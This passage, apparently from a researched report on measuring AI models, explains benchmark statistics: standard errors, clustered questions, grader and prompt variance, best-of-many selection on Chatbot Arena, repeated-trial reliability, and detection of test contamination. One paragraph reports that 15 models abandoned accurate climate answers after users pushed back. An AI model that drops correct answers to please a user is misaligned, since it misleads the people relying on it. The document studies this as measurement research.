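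Answering each question several times can partly make up for having few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, answering each one ten times lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### One test, or all questions like it

NIST AI 800-3 (Keller et al., February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The calculations so far concern generalized accuracy.

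Two models can clearly differ in benchmark accuracy without clearly differing in generalized accuracy. Suppose models A and B always give the same answer to the same question. On 198 questions, A alone is right on 30 and B alone is right on 18. A's benchmark accuracy is certain to be 6.1 points higher, because a rerun would produce the same result. But a different set of 198 questions might have favoured B. By the paired formula, the difference in generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 12.9, so B could still be the better model on questions of this kind.

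Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a set of MMLU questions in several languages. According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the study, some pairs of models differed significantly on GPQA Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula produced intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they included uncertainty from sampling questions even though benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set. The same intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, and running each question several times narrowed them.

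A generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further. In its basic form, such a model assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model's ability − question's difficulty

where *p* is the chance that the model answers the question correctly. The logarithm keeps *p* between 0 and 1, however large the ability or the difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed number to estimate and the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. An analyst who has estimated the curve can average *p* over all the difficulties it allows, instead of only those in the test, to get generalized accuracy. The same equation can place models on a scale of ability.

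The mixed model's accuracy estimates were close to the simple averages, but its intervals were the narrowest. The extra precision depends on the added assumptions. The intervals could be wrong if the question difficulties did not follow the assumed curve, for example because a test contained one group of very easy questions and another of very hard ones. The method offers some ways to check for this.

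It also shows whether a test needs more questions or more repeats. A set of the models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about a table of penguins and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Accuracy varied more from question to question on the penguin task, while the models were less consistent on any given question on the logic task. New questions should therefore help more on the penguin task, and repeats more on the logic task. GPQA Diamond's own difficulty ratings for its questions had little to do with which ones were hard for the models, so a test maker cannot rely on such ratings to balance a test.

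### Questions that share a source

The standard error formula also assumes that one question's result tells you nothing about the next. This is false when ten questions concern the same passage, because an agent that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Analysts call such a group a cluster. If every cluster has *m* questions and the results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

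1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

When ρ = 0, the questions are independent and the factor is 1. When ρ = 1, the factor is *m*, and the ten questions about one passage provide only as much information as one question.

Miller calculated the effect for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, with three or four questions per passage, it rose by only 10%. The correction also works for paired comparisons if the analyst applies it to the differences between the two agents' scores.

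A single large cluster of related questions can greatly increase the variance of a benchmark score. If an agent's results on the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities in the original SimpleQA had a correlation of 0.3, those questions alone would nearly double the variance of the whole score.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and produces many variants of each by changing details such as the numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. When the 100 problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, so the share of them that contained the right value fell from 99% to 51%.

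Clustering was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks picked at random.

An analyst can estimate ρ from the test itself only if the test has enough clusters. Qiu found that resampling whole clusters, a standard way to account for clustering, produced intervals that contained the right value 85% of the time with 10 templates. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the right value, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ. Taking ρ from earlier results on other questions or systems raised the share of intervals containing the right value to between 93% and 98%.

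### Choices that more questions cannot average out

A test maker usually picks one prompt and one grader, and each choice moves the score a little. A lenient grader biases the score, but a different test maker might have picked a stricter one, so across all reasonable choices of grader, leniency acts like another source of chance error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the sum of these errors the total evaluation error.

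Suppose a test has *N* questions, *V* prompt wordings and *M* graders, and repeats each combination *R* times. Leaving out temperature and a few small terms, the variance of the average score is

question/*N* + wording/*V* + grader/*M* + question×wording/(*NV*) + question×grader/(*NM*) + wording×grader/(*VM*) + repetition/(*NVMR*)

Each name stands for a variance. The question×grader variance is large if graders disagree about particular answers, even when they are equally strict overall. In general, each variance is divided by the number of separate draws of it in the average. The repetition term usually matters least because its divisor is the largest. When a test measures several models together, the choice of models adds terms of the same kind.

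With one wording and one grader, *V* and *M* are both 1, so adding questions does not reduce the second, third and sixth terms. Suppose the standard deviation is 40 points for questions, 2 for wordings and 3 for graders, and ignore the rest. With 100 questions, an analyst who allows only for the questions reports a standard error of 4.0 points, while the true one is √(4² + 2² + 3²), or 5.4. With 10,000 questions, the reported error falls to 0.4, but the true one is still 3.6. Because the extra questions shrink the reported error much more than the true one, the analyst's 95% intervals contain the right value about 85% of the time on the small test but only about 17% of the time on the large one.

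Messing found a milder version of this in a simulation based on 4,676 pairs of model responses, which AI graders judged using several prompts. Intervals from a single grader and prompt were reasonably reliable with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs only 78% contained the average over all graders and prompts. Someone who cares only about the score from one grader and prompt can ignore this problem, just as someone interested only in benchmark accuracy can ignore the choice of questions.

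Which choices matter most depends on the test. Messing estimated how much of the variance each choice accounted for in MMLU and in AILuminate, a test for unsafe responses on subjects such as self-harm and violent crime. The AILuminate data consisted of four models' responses to 36 prompts, with three AI graders.

| Source of variation | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 79.9% | 20.8% |
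| Choice of grader | no AI grader | 43.8% |
| Graders disagreeing on particular responses | no AI grader | 16.7% |
| Graders reacting differently to the wording | no AI grader | 12.4% |
| Models tested, including their differences on particular questions | 17.2% | not estimated |
| Prompt wording | 2.7% | under 0.5% |

MMLU has fixed answer keys, so any grader would score a response the same way, and most of the error comes from the choice of questions. On AILuminate, nearly all the responses were safe, and the graders disagreed about the borderline ones. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with eight repeats, would lower it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

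The MMLU shares apply to a sample of 200 questions. Using all 14,000 would shrink the contribution of individual questions about seventyfold but leave the main effect of wording unchanged, so wording could matter more than the choice of questions on the full test.

Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. The published intervals reflect only how much results vary when an agent repeats the same tasks, so they describe benchmark accuracy. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, but on this evidence a buyer has little reason to prefer one model to its neighbour.

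### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Some studies suggest that wording matters much more than it did in Messing's results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the prompts of eight benchmarks, such as adding typos, spaces or quotation marks, without changing the right answers. A single change altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

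For most of the openly available models, Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to prompt changes, while Messing attributes 2.7% to them on MMLU. The two figures measure different things, because Romanou and colleagues analysed single answers and Messing analysed the average score. A new wording that turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right changes 100 answers but not the average. Romanou and colleagues also asked each version of a question only once, so their figure includes answers that would have changed on a second try with the same wording.

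Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt on crude grading. They tried 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points when they scored the model by which answer option it gave the highest probability, but half a point when an AI grader read its written answers instead.

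One of Messing's prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded that prompt. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format, while the largest losses for the two commercial models in *Brittlebench* came from damaged text, such as typos and missing words. Simple paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Scores on short factual questions appear fairly robust when the grader is capable. When people checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, 88% of the questions had the same result with all 12 templates.

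The *Brittlebench* losses are also somewhat too large, because each is the worst result from a group of changes. Even if no change had any effect, the worst of several noisy results would usually fall below the original score.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

The same effect raises the published score when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the highest score. Suppose *K* versions are equally good and their chance errors are independent. The probability that all *K* errors are below *z* standard errors is Φ(*z*)^*K*, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below that point. For ten versions, this probability reaches one half at *z* = 1.50, so the highest-scoring version has an even chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it scores 1.54 standard errors too high.

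| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

On a 198-question test, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points. The highest score among ten such models would therefore average about 75%. With 1,000 questions, it would average about 72.2%.

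Versions that answer the same questions share some of their chance error, since an easy set raises all their scores together. Only the error they don't share can put one version ahead of the others. If a third of the variance is shared, as it would be with Miller's evenly spread question difficulties, the top scorer among ten versions scores 1.26 standard errors too high on average, instead of 1.54.

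The best-known evidence of such selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that some developers could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

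Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, a competing developer, also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so its standard error was about 11, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Chance can therefore easily produce a 17-point gap, and a developer can exploit this by publishing only the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

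LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also objected to a simulation by Singh and colleagues, which estimated that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, saying the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions' ratings varied. LMArena estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the gain fades as new users vote on the released model.

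The operators' figure is plausible. In an even contest, 3,000 votes give a rating a standard error of about 6 points, and 2.25 times that is 14. Messing similarly projects that the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 45 points when models have a median of 163 votes each, but only about 10 points with 3,464 votes, the typical number when a model joins the public ranking. Luck alone could therefore move a model past close rivals but could not produce a 100-point lead. Larger gains would require versions that differ in how much voters like them. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a purpose of the site.

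In an earlier reply, LMArena had said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and keep the best one. Readers also cannot correct for selection unless they know how many versions a developer tried. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena ban the withdrawal of scores and limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena chose a milder remedy. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected another 2,000 votes.

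Fresh votes work because the winning version's earlier luck does not carry over to them. Similarly, the developer of a model taking a knowledge test can choose a version on one set of questions and publish its score on another. Fresh votes or questions do not remove luck in the choice of grader or prompt if those stay the same. Messing projects that, if a single AI grader with one prompt replaced the human voters, a developer could still gain 41 points by picking the best of 27 attempts at 3,464 votes per model. Averaging over three graders and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points.

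## Answering correctly every time

An agent that scores 97% may lack 3% of the facts on the test, or it may have a small chance of answering any question wrong. Testers can't distinguish these cases from a single run, but they can by asking every question several times.

### One right answer in four, or four in four

Let *p* be the agent's chance of answering a particular question correctly on any one try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* tries is

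pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the chance that all *k* answers are right is

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

An agent's score on either measure is the average over all questions, so it depends on how the failures are spread across them. The table shows three agents that each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try.

| Where the failures fall | At least one right in four (pass@4) | All four right (pass^4) |
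|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all questions | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| Half on questions the agent always fails, half evenly across the rest | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| All on questions the agent always fails | 97.0% | 97.0% |

In the first row, every question carries the same 3% risk of failure, so the chance of answering one correctly four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. In the last row, the agent always fails the same 3% of questions and always answers the rest correctly, so repeating the test doesn't change its score.

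If an agent fails a question on every try, it probably does not know the answer or cannot recall it. If it succeeds on some tries, it may know the answer but not produce it reliably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that this difference matters in practice, because a developer can fix or work around a fixed set of failures, but not failures that fall on different tasks in each run.

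Pass@*k* suits tasks where something can pick out the right answer, as a program's tests do for code. Someone who gets four different drug doses from an agent has no such check. Pass@*k* also gives high scores to guessing. An agent that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass@4 of 68%, but a pass^4 of 0.4%.

Testers estimate pass^*k* from a limited number of tries. If an agent was right on *c* of *n* tries, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain no mistake. With five right answers in six, 5 of the 15 groups of four contain no mistake, so the estimate is 33%. A simpler method, raising 5/6 to the fourth power, gives 48%. This method's estimates are too high on average, because a lucky set of tries raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

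### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, applies these measures to easy tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that are not steaming. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family give the same kind of task with different names, order or pictures, and their answers may differ.

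Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts modelled on mistakes that people had shared on social media. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Four people then attempted the first prompt in each family, and the team dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded. After a check for ambiguity and wrong answer keys, 136 of 315 families remained. Because of the filtering, the results overstate how often models fail on easy tasks in general.

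The team gave each of 18 models every prompt six times, without tools. Its main measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four prompts in a family four times. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | One try | At least one right in four | All four right | All 16 in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
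| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. Most of that drop comes from requiring right answers on all four prompts in a family. Requiring four right answers to the same prompt instead of one lowers the average score from 96.9% to 95.5%, and requiring this on all four prompts lowers it by nearly another 10 points. If these models were equally likely to err on every try, they would get all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. Their failures are therefore concentrated on particular prompts, which they tend to get wrong every time. The weaker models are less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall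 comes from prompts a model failed on all six tries, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solved nearly every family at least once. This standard is easy to meet, since one right answer to any of a family's four prompts is enough. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed a prompt, extra tries almost never produced a right answer. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three prompts together drew only 11 wrong answers. Reviewers had confirmed that the variant set the same task and had a clear answer, but it was evidently much harder for models.

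Requiring 16 right answers also magnifies faults in the test. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a flawless agent loses one percentage point on single tries but about four on families, because one wrong key makes the agent fail the whole family. The requirement magnifies the effect of refusals too. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

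The exam is a weak measure of factual knowledge. More than half of the prompts include an image, and visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects, account for 73% of the wrong answers. Most of the text prompts test skills such as rearranging letters or following odd instructions. Only three of the 136 families test whether a model can recognize that something never happened or does not exist.

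The exam also doesn't show that people are more dependable. People were right 90.8% of the time on the first prompts of the final families, but each person answered a prompt only once. Nobody has measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

### Asking for the same fact in different ways

Factual questions allow a stricter test, because a tester can ask for the same fact in different ways. In the study with the Oasis example, Calderon and colleagues used four questions for each fact.

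That study's standard was strict about wording but lenient about repetition, since a model only had to get more than half of its attempted answers to each question right. Over enough tries, a model that was right 60% of the time on each of the four questions would count as knowing the fact, yet it would answer all four correctly in a single pass only 13% of the time.

Hua and colleagues found that 88% of SimpleQA questions had the same result with every template they used. This shows that the instructions mattered little. It doesn't show that the model knew 88% of the facts, because the figure includes questions that the model got wrong every time.

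Testers can also find errors without an answer key by asking questions whose answers constrain one another, such as when someone was born, when they died and how old they were at death. If the three answers conflict, at least one is wrong. The same is true if an agent gives two different answers to a question with a single right answer. If an agent answers each such question twice and its answers differ for 20% of the questions, at least 10% of all its answers are wrong.

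### Asking the same question on different days

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a trial in 2026 with several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Its reporters asked the models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

All the models that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window for a real one corrected themselves after the fact check appeared. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok at first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. The second time, it corrected this but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

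OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had sometimes supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. These objections make the error count a weaker measure of the products most people use. They matter less for measuring whether a model changed its answer, as long as the model and the prompt stayed the same. However, Full Fact did not specify an exact version of ChatGPT or Grok, so the underlying model could have changed between the two dates.

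The trial cannot show whether a model changed its answer because its answers vary at random or because it found a new article. In several cases, the models cited Full Fact's own work. Asking the question several times on each date would help distinguish the two causes. If a model is right three times out of five both before and after publication, it is inconsistent. If it goes from zero out of five to five out of five, the model or the information it can find has probably changed.

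In a larger project that followed, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of these questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification. Staff judged the answers on five criteria, including consistency, which means that a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rephrases the question.

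The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately. There were only a handful of clear consistency failures, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other recurring weaknesses would not show up as inconsistency. Several models gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, a mistake a chatbot can repeat every day. Some presented outdated information as current. If a policy changes during the test, a chatbot that repeats its previously correct answer will be consistent but wrong.

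### Measuring the reliability of agents

Princeton researchers have proposed a broader set of measures for agents that carry out tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve metrics of four kinds:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and consume similar amounts of time and money.
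- Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy after tool failures, changes in data formats or rewording of the instructions.
- Predictability covers calibration, the Brier score, and how often an agent is more confident in a success than in a failure.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks stated rules and how much harm this does.

The overall score averages the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

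The study's preprint covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and corrects a mistake in how the preprint calculated the consistency of outcomes. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because they contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times and also tried five rewordings of the instructions.

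For the consistency of outcomes, the researchers take the share *p* of runs that succeed on each task and average

(2*p* − 1)²

over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well but were more sensitive to superficial rewording. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models.

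Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The consistency metric may also explain part of this result, because a weak model that fails most tasks on every run scores close to 1.

The measure of robustness to rewording has a different weakness. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1, so an agent gets a perfect score even if rewording makes it fail many tasks, as long as it also solves as many others that it failed before. Counting the tasks an agent solves in every version would reveal such changes.

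### When an agent is consistently wrong

An agent that fails a task every time gets no credit for consistency under pass^*k*, but calculating pass^*k* requires an answer key. When no key exists, an agent's agreement with itself can suggest that it knows the answer, but this evidence is weaker if the agent tends to repeat the same mistakes.

Take an agent that is right about 60% of questions. Suppose it gives the same answer four times in a row on 95% of the questions it gets right, but on only 30% of those it gets wrong. Four matching answers then raise the chance that it is right from 60% to

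(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 83%

If the model repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones, the two percentages are equal and the chance stays at 60%, so matching answers are no evidence of knowledge. A model can repeat a mistake very consistently when it has learned a falsehood from its training text, and even different models can then give the same wrong answer.

When an agent gets a question wrong every time, its answers can suggest whether it is guessing or repeating an error. An agent that gives four different wrong birthplaces for the same person is probably guessing, while one that gives the same wrong town four times has probably learned the error or is making the same faulty inference each time. Both agents score zero on that question under pass@4 and pass^4, so a tester who wants to know which fault to correct has to keep the answers as well as the grades.

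On the behavioural reading of knowledge, an agent's answers must be correct as well as consistent. The conditions under which they must stay correct are open to dispute. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back. An agent could do the same even after passing every test that repeats or rewords the question. It may never have had a firm grasp of the fact, or it may have retained the fact but learned to agree with the user. Asking the question again in a new conversation does not settle which explanation is true, because a correct answer there is compatible with both.

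## Test questions that leak to the agent

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a test's questions or answers, either in training or during the test. An agent that has memorised a question and its answer can get it right every time, even if it knows nothing else about the subject.

### How a test reaches a model

Test makers usually publish their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers collecting web text for training may pick them up. Copies also spread to blogs, lecture notes and exam-preparation sites. Running a test can also leak it, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to its developer, which may store them and train later models on them.

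Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data leaves the reworded ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data for the model Olmo 3, looking for texts that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the filters developers commonly use removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

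Synthetic training data can also leak test questions. Developers often use a model to write practice questions for training. If that model was trained on a benchmark, or its prompt includes sample questions from one, it can produce reworded test questions that nobody recognises as copies.

Exact copies of test questions also still end up in training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's later training sets. The developers have since corrected the error.

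An agent that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, even if its model never saw them in training.

### Knowing the fact or remembering the question

A mathematics test should contain problems the model has never seen, but a knowledge test measures which facts the model has already learned. Wikipedia supports most of SimpleQA's answers, and a model that learned them there has the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The score is misleading if the model learned the answers from a copy of the test.

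SimpleQA includes a question about who governed Assam from February to May 1949. The answer is Sri Prakasa. A tester could also reword the question by asking who was governor in April 1949, and ask a neighbouring question about who held the post just before him.

A model that has memorised only the wording of the test will probably fail both the reworded question and the neighbouring one. If it learned the fact itself from a leaked copy, it may answer the reworded question correctly, and in an ordinary sense it now knows who the governor was. But it will probably fail the neighbouring question, which a model that had read about Assam's governors would be more likely to answer. The model that saw the leaked copy has learned only the facts that the published questions test, so its score on them overstates how well it would do on similar questions.

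Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall a fact when asked for it from a different direction, even if they learned it from ordinary text. One such failure therefore proves little about whether a question leaked. A tester needs the average gap between the two directions over many questions, and should compare it with the gap for unpublished questions.

How much a leak raises a score depends on what the model already knew:

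inflation = share of questions leaked × (accuracy on them after the leak − accuracy on them without it)

If 10% of the questions leak and the model's accuracy on them rises from 50% to 90%, its score rises by 4 points. A model that would have answered 95% of the leaked questions correctly without the leak can gain at most half a point. Leaks therefore distort hard tests the most. In practice, nobody can observe how a model would have done without the leak.

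### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct way to detect a leak is to search the training data for the test's text. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by looking for matching strings of 50 characters. The search requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and it only finds copies that kept the original wording.

Text searches also flag questions that haven't leaked. Zhang and colleagues cite a stock phrase from US law school admission tests, "could be a complete and accurate list of the", which matches any text containing similar questions. A question on a knowledge test often shares names and phrases with the encyclopedia article that answers it, and the model is supposed to have learned from such articles.

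A different approach uses the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text, which tends to be higher for text from its training data. If a model assigns a much higher probability to the published wording of a question than to paraphrases of it, that wording was probably in its training data. The comparison is valid only if the paraphrases are as natural as the original, since a clumsy sentence gets a low probability even if neither version was in the training data. It also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

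Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods based on such probabilities on 25 models.

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the test's text with similar text that the model has definitely not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same when no unseen text is available, by training a small model to write some.
- CoDeC puts another item from the same test in front of each one. The extra item usually makes unfamiliar text easier to predict, but helps less, or even hurts, if the model has memorised the test.

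Methods for detecting whether a model has trained on a dataset gave only 201 correct verdicts out of 335. One experiment used sets of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, and the models had trained on half of the sets. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, but only because it flagged every set. LLM Dataset Inference needs unseen text of the same kind as the test, and it raised false alarms when the two differed in ways other than whether the model had seen them.

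A verdict of "no evidence of contamination" may also mean only that the check was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate the smallest leak that a check can find. Suppose a detector gives each question a score, and leaked questions score *e* standard deviations higher than clean ones on average. If a share α of the test has leaked, the average over all questions rises by α*e* standard deviations. With *m* questions, the standard error of that average is 1/√*m* standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak at the 5% level, the rise must be about 2.49 standard errors, so the smallest detectable share is

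α = 2.49 / (*e*√*m*)

If *e* is 0.5, a check of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can reliably detect a leak only if it affects at least 35% of them. For SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, the minimum is about 8%. These are rough estimates, because the formula was unreliable in the researchers' experiments when the sample size it gave was small. The researchers also found that reworded copies leave weaker traces than exact ones, which makes *e* smaller.

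Testers can check for leaks without training data or probabilities by writing a new test of the same kind and comparing scores. The best-known example is GSM1k, a counterpart to the school arithmetic test GSM8K. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the original problems, which suggests that leaks were partly responsible. Leading models showed little or no drop.

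This method assumes that the old and new questions are equally hard. If the new ones are harder by 3 points, every model will appear to have gained 3 points from leaks. The small drops among leading models suggest that GSM1k was a fair match. Matching is harder for factual questions, because their difficulty depends partly on how often each fact appears in the training data, which the question writer usually can't see.

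### How much leaks raise scores

Leaked questions can raise scores on some tests and make little difference on others. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions on six multiple-choice tests overlapped with web text. Models did significantly better on the overlapping questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but the overlap made little difference on MMLU.

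*LeakScale* (2026) therefore argues for measuring how much exposure changes a model's score. Two versions of a model trained on opposite halves of a benchmark, so each served as a control for the other. The leaked material included arbitrary associations that a model could not work out for itself. Exposure changed the scores even after the tasks were reworded and restructured, so rewording a question will not always reveal a leak. The experiments covered programming tasks and deliberate exposure late in training, so stray copies on the web could have a different effect.

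Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate a test question in different words. When they mixed reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, into training data at that rate, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the data. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual training data, so the experiment shows only how much a leak could raise MuSR scores.

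The gain on questions that had not leaked probably wouldn't occur on a knowledge test. Reasoning problems from one test often have similar solutions, but an agent that learns who governed Assam in 1949 can't work out from that who governed Bihar. Leaked factual questions should help an agent mainly on those same questions, apart from giving it practice with the test's format.

Medical exams provide some direct evidence. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 12 models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap widened to 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the options.

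If leaks caused the whole 7.4-point gap and affected a quarter of the questions, they would add about 1.9 points to the score. The real effect could be smaller, because distinctive options may make a question easier both to reconstruct and to answer. It could also be larger, because a model may be unable to reconstruct some leaked questions.

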